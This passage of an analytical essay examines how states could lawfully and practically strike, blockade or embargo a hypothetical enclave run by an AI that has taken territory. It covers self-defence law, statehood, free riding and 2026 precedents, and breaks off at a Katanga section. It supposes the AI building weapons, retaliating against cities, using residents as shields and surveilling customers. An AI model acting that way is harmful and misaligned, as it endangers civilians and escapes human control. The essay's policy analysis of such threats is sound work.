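Most governments and lawyers accept that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent, but the force must also be necessary. The usual source for this is a nineteenth-century dispute over the ship Caroline, in which Britain and the United States agreed that the need for self-defence must leave "no choice of means". An enclave that waited until it was strong enough would give the coalition no imminent attack to point to.

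Danger alone does not give states legal authority to attack. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) quotes the American view at the time, that attacking a state is not justified merely because it has the military capacity to destroy another.

The requirement that an attack be imminent fits an enclave poorly. A government that puts the chance of disaster at 20 percent may have good reason to act, as the earlier arithmetic showed, but a risk of catastrophe at some unknown date is not an imminent attack. By the time an attack was imminent and a strike might be legal, the AI might have built enough factories and weapons to survive it.

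Some lawyers would define imminence more broadly. Daniel Bethlehem, a former British government lawyer, drew up principles under which imminence depends partly on whether the victim is likely to get another good chance to defend itself. Tsagourias notes that the United States, Britain and Australia have acknowledged these principles, but that the principles have not been widely accepted. A coalition could argue that its last chance to destroy the enclave was approaching, but it would still need evidence that an attack was coming, and there would be very little if the enclave was quiet.

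Grimal and Pollard, in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity* (2022), go much further. They want to let AI systems authorise force against serious threats that are not yet imminent. They argue that a machine could forecast events years ahead and establish that force will eventually be the last resort, though they accept that the law doesn't generally allow this now. The rule would be awkward to adopt against an enclave, because governments would have to trust one AI's forecast about another, and an enclave that won recognition as a state could claim the same right to attack them first.

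### Why a blockade counts as aggression

International law groups blockades with bombing, even if the warships turn freighters around without firing. Article 3(c) of the 1974 definition of aggression lists "the blockade of the ports or coasts of a State" alongside invasion and bombardment. This is because a blockade works only if the ships enforcing it are prepared to shoot. Schmitt and McLaughlin therefore treat a blockade as a use of force from the start. They think one on the scale threatened against Venezuela would entitle the target to fight back.

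The UN Definition of Aggression preserves the UN Charter's exceptions, so a blockade can still be legal if the Security Council authorises it or a state imposes it in self-defence. Without an exception, a good motive doesn't make a blockade legal, because Article 5 of the definition rules out any political, economic, military or other justification for aggression.

A coalition could not avoid the problem of aggression by refusing to call the enclave a state. If the enclave is part of the host, its coast is the host's coast, and blockading it without the host's permission is aggression against the host. If the enclave has become a state in fact, the definition of aggression still applies, because it expressly covers states that others don't recognise.

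Using Kennedy's word "quarantine" would not help either. Pentagon officials also preferred the word during the Venezuelan crisis, according to PBS News. But two of the scholars Schmitt and McLaughlin cite, Quincy Wright and Yoram Dinstein, thought even Kennedy's quarantine of Cuba was unlawful.

Under the law of naval warfare, a coalition also couldn't blockade only chips and machine tools, because a blockade in the strict legal sense has to cover all traffic except humanitarian goods. Schmitt and McLaughlin found that President Trump's plan didn't meet this requirement because it applied only to oil tankers under sanctions. During an armed conflict, the coalition could instead publish a list of contraband, meaning goods bound for the enemy that are useful in war, and search ships for them. Chips could easily be added to the list. But contraband rules apply only to goods going in, so they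 wouldn't stop the enclave from exporting medicines to pay for the next shipment.

A blockade must also leave neighbouring ports open. The American blockade of Iran in 2026 made an exception for ships bound for other countries' ports, and Opinio Juris' *A Blockade by the Book* (2026) argues that without this exception the operation would have been an unlawful closure of an international strait. Neighbours' shipping would therefore give some protection to an enclave beside a busy strait or harbour.

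A government that blockades a non-state group under these rules also tacitly recognises the group as a belligerent, a warring party with some of a state's legal standing. A coalition that blockaded the enclave this way would therefore be treating the AI as an enemy power, even if it insisted that the AI was a dangerous machine.

### People inside the enclave

If people lived in the enclave, the coalition could not legally starve them out, though how far that rule reaches is disputed. The Newport Manual, a recent expert guide to naval warfare, prohibits a blockade that is "solely intended" to starve civilians or deprive them of what they need to survive, which could allow a blockade that starves them in pursuit of another goal. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law is stricter. It holds that a blockade becomes unlawful if it denies civilians essential goods, and that military necessity does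 not justify stopping relief. *Encirclement, Deprivation, and Humanity* reports that some have even questioned whether the ban on starvation covers encirclement at sea, and describes the law on this point as confused.

Residents would still have legal protection even though no treaty was written with an AI in mind. IIHL's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994), a restatement of the rules by experts, keeps civilians under "the principles of humanity" in cases that no agreement covers.

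The rule should be easier to follow here than in an ordinary siege in one respect. Food sent to a besieged city usually feeds its garrison too, but computers don't need food, so a coalition could let in grain and insulin without giving the AI much. Fuel and spare parts are harder to let in safely, because diesel meant for a hospital generator can also run a server hall, and the AI would decide where it went. The AI might also deliberately let residents suffer and publish the pictures, or keep them near its machines to make both a blockade and a strike more difficult.

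A strike on the enclave's data centres would raise similar questions. *Clouds of war* (UNIDIR, 2026) describes the drone strikes on three Amazon data centres in the Gulf on 1 March 2026 as the first documented deliberate attack on commercial data centres in a military operation. A data centre is a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A hall running the enclave's air defences would meet both conditions, even if backup copies existed elsewhere. The attackers would still have to take account of any clinic or waterworks that depended on the same machines.

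### When the enclave claims to be a state

An enclave might prefer to have no host state. The usual test of statehood comes from the Montevideo Convention, which a group of American countries signed in 1933. Under the Convention, a state should have a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states.

An enclave could show fairly easily that it has territory. An AI that could negotiate trade agreements and keep them would have a fair claim to the capacity for foreign relations. The 1933 Montevideo Convention doesn't say that a government must consist of people, presumably because its drafters saw no need to, and the AI could appoint a human president anyway. The strongest objection concerns population. A site containing only robots and servers would almost certainly fail this requirement, unless states decided to count AIs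 as inhabitants. But there is no minimum number, and Tuvalu belongs to the UN with roughly 10,000 people. An enclave with as many permanent residents as a small town could make a respectable argument.

Outsiders could reply that the government wasn't independent or that its people had never chosen it. States today also tend to withhold recognition from territories seized by illegal force. After Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974 and the north of the island declared independence in 1983, the Security Council called the declaration invalid and asked states not to recognise it. The UN had also used this policy, known as collective non-recognition, against white-ruled Rhodesia.

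Most lawyers hold that a state exists once it meets the criteria for statehood, whether or not others recognise it. In practice each government decides for itself whether to recognise a state, and recognition brings embassies, treaties and easier access to banks. Joining the UN requires a recommendation from the Security Council, so a single permanent member's veto could keep the enclave out. But Article 2(4) of the UN Charter protects "any state" from the threat or use of force, including states outside the UN.

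As long as everyone agrees that the territory belongs to the host, the host can invite a coalition in. But a government that recognises the enclave no longer accepts the host's right to do that, and will regard the same operation as an invasion. It can also sign a defence treaty with the enclave, sell it weapons and station troops there at its request. The enclave could also register ships under its own flag.

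Recognition from a single state may be enough for an enclave to survive. Only Turkey recognises Northern Cyprus, and the territory has lasted for more than four decades with Turkish soldiers and trade.

Somaliland shows how states' shared refusal to recognise a territory can start to weaken. It declared independence from Somalia in 1991 and has its own currency, army and elections, yet no UN member recognised it for more than three decades. In January 2024 it announced that Ethiopia would recognise it in return for access to the sea. Somalia and its partners objected, and by December Ethiopia had reaffirmed its respect for Somalia's territory. On 26 December 2025, Israel recognised Somaliland. Somalia, Egypt, Turkey and the African Union condemned the decision but could not cancel it.

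Israel's recognition of Somaliland did not bind other states or make Somaliland a UN member, but it meant that the next government to consider recognition would not have to go first. An AI enclave would be much more alarming to recognise than Somaliland, which threatens nobody, so more states might refuse. But the enclave might also have far more to offer them. Even a joint refusal to recognise a territory doesn't stop companies from doing business there. A Dubai company was running Somaliland's main port years before Israel's recognition.

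### How far the law restrains states

Two American operations in early 2026 suggest that the law by itself doesn't stop a powerful state that has decided to use force. On 3 January, American forces struck targets in Venezuela and seized President Maduro. President Trump then announced that the United States would run the country for the time being, according to UN Secretary-General Guterres's remarks to the Security Council (2026). Washington described the operation as protecting Americans from drug traffickers (Global Issues, *Security Council Divided on United States’ Venezuela Action*, 2026), while Venezuela called it an armed attack. Guterres had already warned of a "dangerous precedent" (UN News, *Security Council LIVE*, 2026). American allies joined the criticism in the Council (Daily Sabah, *UN meeting highlights backlash over US capture of Venezuela leader*, 2026), but the Council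 took no further action.

The attack on Iran began on 28 February. Ten days later the United States sent the Security Council a letter justifying the war as self-defence and collective self-defence of Israel (McBrien 2026, *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on 'Operation Epic Fury' to UNSC*). Writing in Just Security, a lawyer who used to help draft such letters finds it unconvincing. The letter cited no attack by Iran on Israel that would justify the war, and it supported its claim of an imminent threat with Iranian conduct going back to 1979. Middle East Eye reports that more than 100 legal experts based in the United States also called the war unjustified. Khachatryan's claim that Washington has given up even pretending to comply goes slightly too far, since it did send the letter, but a justification sent ten days into a war can't have done much to restrain it.

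Among allied governments, Britain, France and Germany said they had not taken part in the attack and avoided the question of its legality, while Canada and Australia expressed support. Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen saw the mild response as a sign of wider dissatisfaction with the ban on the use of force and suggested that the law should change. Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026) rejects their argument and calls the attack a war of aggression.

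If Shany and Cohen are right about where opinion is heading, a strike on an enclave would become easier, because a government that thought the AI had to be stopped could act on its own judgement, cite Iran as a precedent, and expect its allies to say little. Khachatryan warns that China, Russia, India and every other state could use the same precedent. Those states would include some with bad reasons for attacking a neighbour's data centres.

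But silence is weak evidence that governments have changed their minds about the law. Canada and the Europeans depended on the United States for trade or defence, and they had seen that critics could face retaliation. OPB's *Trump threatens to cut off trade with Spain* (2026) reported that Trump made the threat after Spain refused to let American forces use bases there for strikes that the Charter didn't cover.

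France joined Spain and Italy in refusing to help American aircraft attack Iran, according to DW, and Spain said it would cooperate only within international law. Britain also refused its bases at first, then allowed their use for "collective self-defence", according to Reuters' *Spain refuses to let US use bases for Iran attacks* (2026). The legal description of the mission therefore affected what help Britain would give. Fifteen American aircraft left the Spanish bases, though at least seven of them landed in Germany.

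Legal doubts can weaken a blockade too. Mark Nevitt argued in CNAS's *Mined and Blockaded* (2026) that the legality of the blockade of Iran would affect how willing allies were to take part and how well it worked. Khachatryan wants governments to limit intelligence sharing and basing rights wherever they might support unlawful force. A coalition against an enclave would need both shared intelligence and basing rights.

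The damage to trust may be the more serious harm. Schmitt and McLaughlin found that US claims about Venezuela as a major source of drugs did not stand up to scrutiny, and American lawmakers briefed on the Iran intelligence said it showed no imminent threat. Suppose the same government announced next year that an AI had taken over territory in a country it disliked, and that only force would help. Even if the warning were true, other governments would remember the claims about Venezuela and Iran, and many would want to see the evidence themselves before lending an airbase or stopping a ship.

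## Who bears the cost of a strike or a blockade

Governments that accepted the evidence and had a legal case would still have to decide who would bear the losses from a strike or blockade. They could lose trade, ships and aircraft, and perhaps a city if the AI retaliated, so each government would be tempted to free ride on the others.

The economist Mancur Olson explained the problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose that removing the enclave is worth 10 units to each of ten states and costs 30 in total. Together the states would have a net gain of 70, but a state acting alone would bear the full cost of 30 for a benefit of 10, so none does. If one of the ten has more to lose and values the enclave's removal at 40, it will act alone for a net gain of 10, and the other nine will benefit without contributing.

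If all ten are equal, they could split the cost so that each pays 3 and gains a net 7. However, any one of them can do better by dropping out. The other nine would each pay about 3.3 for a benefit of 10, so the operation would still go ahead and the dropout would gain the full 10. Members have the same incentive to leave until only four remain, each paying 7.5 for a net gain of 2.5. If one of the four leaves, the other three would each have to pay 10 for a benefit of 10, so they have no reason to continue. Each of the four is therefore pivotal, meaning that its choice alone decides whether joint action happens, and none of them gains by leaving.

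So a small coalition can be more stable than a large one. But it is hard to decide which four of the ten states will form it, since each would rather be among the six that contribute nothing.

### The largest state usually pays most

Olson later applied this reasoning to military alliances in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966). The paper describes two imaginary allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which face the same costs, but Big Atlantis values defence more and would buy more of it on its own. Once they are allies and Big Atlantis has bought as much as it wants, Little Atlantis already has more protection than it would have bought alone, so it buys none. In a more realistic version, free protection leaves the small ally with money to spare, and it spends some of that on defence, but it still pays less than its proportionate share.

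NATO's budgets in 1964 mostly fitted the theory. The United States spent 9 percent of its national product on defence, Germany 5.5 percent, Belgium 3.7 percent and Luxembourg 1.7 percent. Portugal had the second-smallest economy of the fourteen members in Olson and Zeckhauser's data, yet it spent 7.7 percent, second only to the United States. Portugal was then fighting to keep its African colonies, which gave it a reason to spend that had little to do with protecting its allies.

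Sandler (1993), in *The Economic Theory of Alliances*, surveys the later "joint product" model, in which military spending produces private benefits for the spender as well as shared ones. States might also have private reasons to act against an enclave. A neighbour could expect the AI to expand into its territory first, and a great power might hope to capture the enclave's technology. Such states would contribute more than the simple theory predicts, though a great power seeking the technology would also make its partners nervous.

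Olson and Zeckhauser expected the pattern to disappear in an all-out war, when a country wants all the defence it can get and doesn't cut back because it has gained an ally. Britain kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 even as the United States mobilised. Governments might behave this way towards an enclave if they believed their survival was at stake within months. A government that saw a one-in-five chance of disaster at some unknown date would probably do less if its allies did more, like a NATO member in 1964.

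### A strike needs one volunteer

The damage from free riding depends on how many states have to contribute. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished between shared benefits by how individual efforts combine to produce them. A best-shot good is one that a single sufficient effort secures for everyone. A weakest-link good is limited by the smallest contribution, as when several farmers each maintain a stretch of the same sea wall and the water comes in at the lowest point.

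Scott Barrett's 2007 book on global public goods applies much the same distinction to states. Anomaly (2009) explains in *Why Cooperate?*, a review of the book, that one country with the right missiles could divert an asteroid for everyone, but polio is eradicated only if every country eliminates it. A strike on an enclave is close to a best-shot good, because one successful attack removes the danger for everyone. A blockade is closer to a weakest-link good, because it also relies on suppliers and neighbours to stop their own trade.

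A strike therefore seems easier to arrange than a blockade, but Anomaly warns that countries also tend to provide too little of a best-shot good, because their leaders would rather leave the burden to another country able to bear it.

Game theorists call this standoff the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose N equal states could each destroy the enclave at a cost of c, and every state gains b, which is more than c, if at least one does. Each would prefer that another state act. If they cannot agree on which one will, each has to guess what the others will do.

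Let q be the probability that any one state holds back. A state that acts gains b − c. A state that holds back gains b unless all the other N − 1 states hold back too, which happens with probability q^(N−1), so its average gain is b × (1 − q^(N−1)). In equilibrium, acting and holding back are equally attractive, so q^(N−1) = c/b. The probability that all N states hold back is then q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

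If acting costs a tenth of the benefit, the chance that no state acts is 1 percent with two capable states and about 8 percent with ten. Each state acts 90 percent of the time when there are two but only 23 percent of the time when there are ten, and having more states doesn't make up for each being less likely to act. The cost matters even more than the number of states. If acting costs half the benefit, the chance that no state acts is 25 percent with two states and 46 percent with ten.

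Governments do not choose at random, and a handful of capable states could talk and agree on which of them will act. The model is better read as a warning about leaving that decision open. It also treats the states as equals. In practice, very few could attack a well-defended territory, and one of them would often be the obvious candidate because of its strength or its closeness to the danger. States would then not have to guess who should act, but the outcome would depend on how one government judges what it stands to lose.

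The losses from acting would probably grow over time. An attacker's losses might equal a tenth of the strike's benefit while the enclave has no missiles, and half of it once the AI can hit the attacker's cities. Every capable state would then have more reason to hope that another went first, in addition to any other doubts it had about a preventive strike.

### A blockade needs nearly everyone

Suppose the enclave could buy the parts it needs from any of 20 suppliers, and each has a 95 percent chance of complying with the blockade. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 comply is only 36 percent. For that chance to reach 90 percent, each supplier would have to be about 99.5 percent likely to comply.

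This somewhat understates a blockade's chances, because one small supplier may be unable to meet all the enclave's needs, and the navy can stop some of what it sends. If the blockade can work without one supplier's participation, its chance of success rises to 74 percent, and if it can work without two, to 92 percent. So a coalition would want to know how much leakage, including smuggling, it could tolerate. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) examines cases like these, in which the smallest contribution matters most but doesn't alone determine the outcome, and finds that suitable institutions produce more cooperation.

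A weakest-link good such as a blockade also gives suppliers less reason to free ride. A supplier that knows its own sales would ruin the blockade cannot leave the work to others. Hirshleifer concluded that free riding should be least serious for weakest-link goods and most serious for best-shot goods. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this in games where the players contributed in turn, and the results strongly supported it.

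Large groups do much worse at this than small ones, though. In an experiment that John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published in 1990, groups of 14 to 16 students each chose a number from 1 to 7. Everyone earned the most if they all chose 7, but a player who chose a high number earned less whenever somebody else chose a low one. The lowest choice soon fell to 1 in every large group, while most pairs reached 7. Players in the large groups gained nothing by letting the others down, but they couldn't rely on each other to choose high numbers.

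A blockade is an assurance game, in which each player wants to join only if it expects enough others to join. Suppose a successful blockade is worth 10 to each of 20 supplier governments, each gives up 4 by joining, and a single defection makes the blockade worthless. A government should then join if it sees more than a 40 percent chance that all 19 others will. If it thinks each of them is 95 percent reliable, that chance is 38 percent and it should stay out. At 96 percent, the chance is 46 percent and it should join. A one-point drop in confidence could therefore prevent a blockade that all 20 governments wanted.

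Writers on AI policy disagree about whether states are in this position. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the race to build superintelligence as a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game. It argues that states would prefer mutual restraint and will race only if they expect others to. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which both would be better off cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Cooperation becomes possible in the model once the two countries also face growing shared risks, such as misalignment.

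Both papers are about building powerful AI, but the difference between the two games also matters for a blockade. If suppliers mainly fear being the only ones to give up their trade, they need reassurance that the others will comply. But if a supplier could charge the enclave very high prices once all its competitors had stopped selling, reassurance would only make cheating more tempting, and the coalition would need a way to punish it.

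States would rather leave punishment to others. Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, make this point about NATO and American pressure on Denmark to give up Greenland. Even if most members privately support a rule against such pressure, each has reason to hope that another will confront the United States. Adl and Williams treat enforcement as an assurance game with a tipping point, where one refusal can leave the coalition too small to enforce anything.

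The Montreal Protocol, under which governments phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the best example of how to overcome these problems. Once enough countries had signed, members imposed trade sanctions on countries that refused to comply. Barrett argues that the sanctions made it expensive to stay out and reassured each member that the others would do their part, an account Anomaly finds plausible but incomplete. By contrast, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change applied to only 38 wealthy countries, so more than 150 others could free ride.

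Anomaly adds that the ozone problem was cheaper to solve, because the harmful chemicals had inexpensive substitutes and fossil fuels did not. An embargo on an enclave could copy the Montreal Protocol by taking effect only when a set number of suppliers had signed, and by penalising trade with those that stayed out. But governments would find it much easier to sign if they could buy the enclave's medicines and software elsewhere.

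### Experiments with a shared disaster

Some laboratory experiments add a disaster that a group can prevent only by raising enough money. Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) put students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, each student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group reached €120 by the end, everyone kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, the students risked losing all their remaining money. The researchers told them the probability of this at the start, which was 90 percent for ten groups, 50 percent for another ten and 10 percent for the last ten.

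A fair share of the target was €20, which left each player €20 to keep. If everyone paid nothing and took the risk, each player would keep an average of €4 when the risk was 90 percent, €20 when it was 50 percent and €36 when it was 10 percent. Five of the ten groups reached the target at the highest risk, one did at the middle risk and none did at the lowest. The low-risk groups had good reason not to pay. The failure of half the high-risk groups is more worrying, because their players stood to keep more money by reaching the target and they only narrowly missed it.

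Those players knew exactly how much they had to raise. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) studied what happens when people know that a danger point exists but not where it is. Each of ten players could contribute up to 20 chips, of which ten cost 10 cents each and ten cost €1 each. Each chip contributed paid every member of the group 5 cents. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. The players could propose a target and pledge contributions beforehand, but their pledges were not binding.

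When the players knew the threshold was 150 chips, most groups avoided the disaster. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference, but cooperation collapsed when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips.

In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range and found a fairly sharp dividing line between narrow ranges, where groups often avoided the disaster, and wide ones, where they almost never did. A wide range makes cheating profitable. Suppose a group has contributed just enough to be certain of safety. A player who takes back one of the expensive chips saves 95 cents, after subtracting the 5 cents it would have returned. If the range is 100 chips wide, this adds a 1 percent chance of losing €15, an average loss of 15 cents. If the range is 10 chips wide, it adds a 10 percent chance, an average loss of €1.50, which is more than the player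 saves.

Nobody would know exactly how much trade an enclave could lose and still keep growing, or when outsiders would lose the ability to destroy it. If a blockade might need anywhere from half the suppliers to all of them to work, each supplier could persuade itself that its own sales would make no difference. A coalition might therefore gain more from finding out exactly which parts the enclave couldn't do without than from describing the catastrophe in more detail. The results from Milinski's low-risk groups suggest that the coalition would still have to convince governments that the catastrophe was likely.

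Students are an imperfect stand-in for governments, and in some ways the experiments were probably too pessimistic. Governments deal with each other for decades, sign treaties, and can threaten or pay a partner that hesitates. Most of the players had no such tools. But the players were equally rich, faced the same loss, and believed what the researchers told them about the danger. Governments would differ on all three, and their leaders would also have to answer to voters and exporters. The disaster in the laboratory also didn't fight back or offer anyone a private deal, as an AI might. The experiments are decent evidence that a vague danger point weakens cooperation. They don't show how often governments would succeed, and the success of five groups out of ten doesn't mean a coalition would have even odds.

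### The coalition against Islamic State

Governments have sometimes done much better than the students. In June 2014 the Islamic State group captured Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities, and it soon ruled several million people across Iraq and Syria. The United States began bombing it in August and started assembling a coalition in September. The coalition had about 60 members by the end of the year and later more than 80. Iran and Russia fought the group outside the coalition. The Islamic State lost its last territory in March 2019.

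Only about a dozen members of the coalition against the Islamic State carried out air strikes. Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, France, Jordan and the Netherlands joined the bombing in Iraq, and Bahrain, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were among those that bombed targets in Syria. The United States carried out roughly three-quarters of the strikes in the first year and a half, and over nine in ten of those in Syria. Other members trained soldiers, supplied weapons, targeted the group's finances or did little beyond joining. Iraqi, Kurdish and allied Syrian forces did most of the ground fighting and suffered most of the coalition side's deaths.

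Several countries also limited their part in the campaign. British MPs approved strikes in Iraq in September 2014 but didn't extend them to Syria until December 2015. The United Arab Emirates suspended its combat flights for several weeks after Islamic State captured a Jordanian pilot. Canada brought its jets home in early 2016 after a change of government. The campaign continued because the United States could fill the gaps, much as Olson and Zeckhauser would have expected of the largest ally.

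The campaign against Islamic State is a hopeful case, since a large and mixed group of states did remove a hostile power from its territory. But Islamic State was an unusually easy enemy to unite against. It filmed itself murdering hostages and organised attacks abroad, so nobody could doubt that it was hostile. No state recognised it, and it had little to sell except smuggled oil. Bombing it was fairly safe because it had no air force and few air defences. Iraq's government had also asked for help. Even so, the campaign took more than four years. A quiet enclave with good missiles, valuable exports and a friendly host would be a much harder target.

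### Calls for ships at Hormuz

The response to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 is much less encouraging. Iran closed the strait to most shipping after the United States and Israel attacked it on 28 February. About a fifth of the world's oil had passed through the strait, so many countries wanted it reopened. In mid-March, President Trump wrote that "many countries" would send warships and named China, France, Japan, South Korea and Britain among those affected, gCaptain reported.

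The replies ranged from vague to negative. Japan, Australia and several European allies said they had no plans to send escorts, according to Arab News' *Allies rule out naval role in Strait of Hormuz* (2026). China's embassy in Washington spoke of the duty of "all parties" to keep energy flowing, and South Korea's foreign ministry said only that it "takes note" of the request, according to The Nation Thailand's *Trump's push for allied warships in Hormuz meets muted response*. Bloomberg Government's *US Allies Wary of Joining Trump's Strait of Hormuz Mission* (2026) reported that European Union foreign ministers refused to extend the bloc's existing Red Sea naval mission to Hormuz. Extending it would have required every member's consent, and Transport Topics' *Trump Struggles to Rally Allies for Hormuz Plan* described resistance in Berlin and elsewhere.

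On 19 March, seven allies announced their support for a potential coalition, but their statement committed no ships, according to Axios' *Seven U.S. allies back potential Strait of Hormuz coalition* (2026). Ya Libnan's *Six U.S. allies back potential coalition to reopen the Strait of Hormuz* (2026), a reprint of an earlier Axios report, reports that many European governments held back while President Macron of France opposed the idea. The British prime minister and NATO's secretary general then persuaded him, and Japan joined at the last minute. The governments were evidently watching each other, as players in an assurance game would. But they were deciding only whether to sign a statement, and France, Germany, Italy and Japan had all publicly ruled out sending warships during the war.

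Britain and France later planned their own multinational mission, meant to reassure crews and insurers by clearing mines and possibly escorting ships after a peace deal (Leicester, *What to know about the demining and escort mission*, 2026). Fewer countries took part as the commitments became more specific. More than 40 were represented at a meeting of defence ministers, according to the UK government's *UK to contribute drones jets and warship to multinational mission*. Twenty-five endorsed the UK Ministry of Defence's *Joint statement on the Multinational Military Mission for the Strait of Hormuz* (2026). In October, The National's *French warships 'ready to go now' for Gulf deployment, says admiral* (2026) reported that at least ten European NATO members would contribute, and only in a "permissive environment".

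In July, the Trump administration urged Britain and France to lead a joint patrol of the Strait of Hormuz, but European allies insisted on an enduring ceasefire first, as McLeary and Webber (2026) reported in *Allies shrug as US pushes for Strait of Hormuz patrol*. France sent two minehunters, two frigates and a patrol aircraft to the region that month. In late October, Gulf News' *Europe's Navy Eyes Hormuz* reported that the mission was still waiting for the fighting to end.

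In the meantime, the United States protected shipping largely by itself. At the end of November, American commanders said that more than 4,000 commercial ships had crossed under US military protection, including tankers carrying 2 billion barrels of oil (JNS, *US forces thwart Iranian mine-laying attempt in Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). The crossing was still dangerous. International Business Times' *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone* cites a count of 17 tankers struck since the beginning of November.

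India sent warships to escort Indian ships and others bound for Indian ports. In March, The Maritime Executive's *UK and France Forming Multinational Effort for Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported that India had also arranged safe passage for several tankers and that Thailand had got one through with Oman's help. A government can reserve escorts and safe passage for its own ships, so they are easier to justify than opening the strait to everybody. A state that helped to remove an enclave could keep much less of the benefit for itself.

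Many governments had reasons to refuse beyond letting the largest ally pay while they waited, though all this looks a lot like free riding. European Interest's *Allies not yielding to Trump's strong-arm pressure on Iran* quotes the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, as saying "We were not consulted," and also lists earlier quarrels over tariffs and Greenland. In NTU Singapore's *Trump gets chilly response from allies over demand on Hormuz* (2026), Dylan Loh, a professor at Nanyang Technological University, said countries were wary of endangering troops and saw no clear endgame. Bloomberg's *US allies are steering clear of naval mission in Hormuz Strait* (2026) reports that the American blockade of Iran, which began in April, further complicated the planning. Some of these governments might well have sent ships if Iran had closed the strait unprovoked.

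That objection would not apply if nobody had provoked the enclave, but the danger would be harder to avoid. European governments were willing to clear mines once the shooting stopped. Against an armed enclave, most of the work would have to be done while the AI could still shoot back. A government that wanted partners for that work would do better to consult them before it fired anything, while they could still influence the aims and the plan. It would have to weigh this against the delay and the risk that the AI would learn of the talks.

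## Economic ties to the enclave and leaks in a blockade

A state that stopped trading with an enclave would face missing deliveries and idle factories within weeks. The benefit would be a lower chance of a disaster that might never have happened anyway.

The cost of a trade ban would also fall mainly on companies that can lobby effectively against it. Suppose a ban gives each of a country's 50 million people extra safety worth $60, or $3 billion in total. It costs the economy $2 billion, of which five companies bear $1.5 billion. The country gains $1 billion overall, but hardly anyone will contact a minister over $60, while each of the five companies stands to lose $300 million and will spend heavily on lobbying.

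Waiting makes this worse, because customers come to depend on a supplier. They close their own factories, train staff on the supplier's products and let their old skills lapse. In the earlier example, a state that put the chance of disaster at 20 percent expected to lose 200 units by doing nothing. If cutting off trade costs such a state 100 units today, it should be willing to act. If that cost grows by a quarter every year while the danger stays the same, it reaches 195 after three years, just below the expected loss, and 244 after four, when acting no longer makes sense.

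### What an enclave would sell and what it would need

An enclave could sell AI services, chips, drugs and machines, and buyers would feel the loss of some sooner than others. AI services, such as programming or medical advice, would stop as soon as someone cut the connection. Chips and machines already delivered would mostly keep working, although the enclave might be able to disable them remotely and would stop sending spare parts. Pharmacies would have weeks or months of drugs in stock, but before another manufacturer could replace the enclave's supply, it would have to learn how to make each drug and get a regulator's approval.

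Many countries already rely on data centres run by foreign companies. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 percent of the total investment. The figures are rough, since the researchers could not identify an operator for about half of the projects. They conclude that having a data centre on its soil does not by itself give a country control over its computing. If a government let the enclave's companies run its data centres, its tax office and hospitals could stop working when it joined an embargo.

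The enclave would need customers mainly for the money to buy what it couldn't yet make, and perhaps for political protection.

A coalition could cut off some trade with the enclave and keep the rest. If every maker of an essential machine refused to sell it to the enclave, the coalition could keep buying the enclave's medicines, because the enclave couldn't use the money to buy the machine. If some makers were still selling, the medicine money would pay for smuggling. Continued purchases would also make customers more dependent on the enclave, so the arrangement would only work temporarily.

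Customers would probably need more of the enclave's exports as the enclave became self-sufficient, so an embargo could end up hurting only the governments that imposed it.

### Chokepoints

An embargo is close to a weakest-link good, so it is easier to arrange when few participants have to cooperate. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why some kinds of trade depend on only a few hubs. Businesses prefer to join the network that everybody else already uses, and networks are cheaper to run through a central point. Over time, a large share of the world's payments or data comes to pass through a handful of hubs, mostly in rich countries and especially the United States.

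A government with legal authority over a hub can monitor what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could see every prisoner. It can also deny others the use of the hub, which they call the "chokepoint effect". Both require suitable domestic laws and institutions. The United States and its allies could do both with SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international transfers, as long as they agreed with each other. The United States could also monitor internet traffic, but it had no domestic institutions for cutting another country off from the internet.

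Monitoring an enclave's payments might be as valuable as cutting off its supplies, because payment records could show who was supplying it and through which companies. The best supply to cut off is probably chipmaking equipment. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands and a few other governments could deny them to the enclave without the consent of 20 suppliers. Farrell and Newman exclude from their argument commodities that many countries sell and that need no shared network, so steel, copper and diesel would be much harder to withhold. The enclave's online exports would also be much harder to block if governments still lacked the legal power to disconnect it.

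An enclave could itself become a hub. Farrell and Newman note that users find it hard to leave an established network because a rival has to persuade many of them to move together. If thousands of companies had built their work around the enclave's AI services and exchanged data through them, each might stay because the others had. The AI could then watch its customers and threaten to cut them off, and no foreign court or parliament could restrain it.

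### Katanga, 1960 to 1963

The closest precedent for a rich breakaway enclave with foreign backers is Katanga, in the south of the Congo. The Congo became independent from Belgium on 30 June 1960, and its army mutinied within days. On 11 July, Katanga's leader, Moïse Tshombe, declared the province independent.

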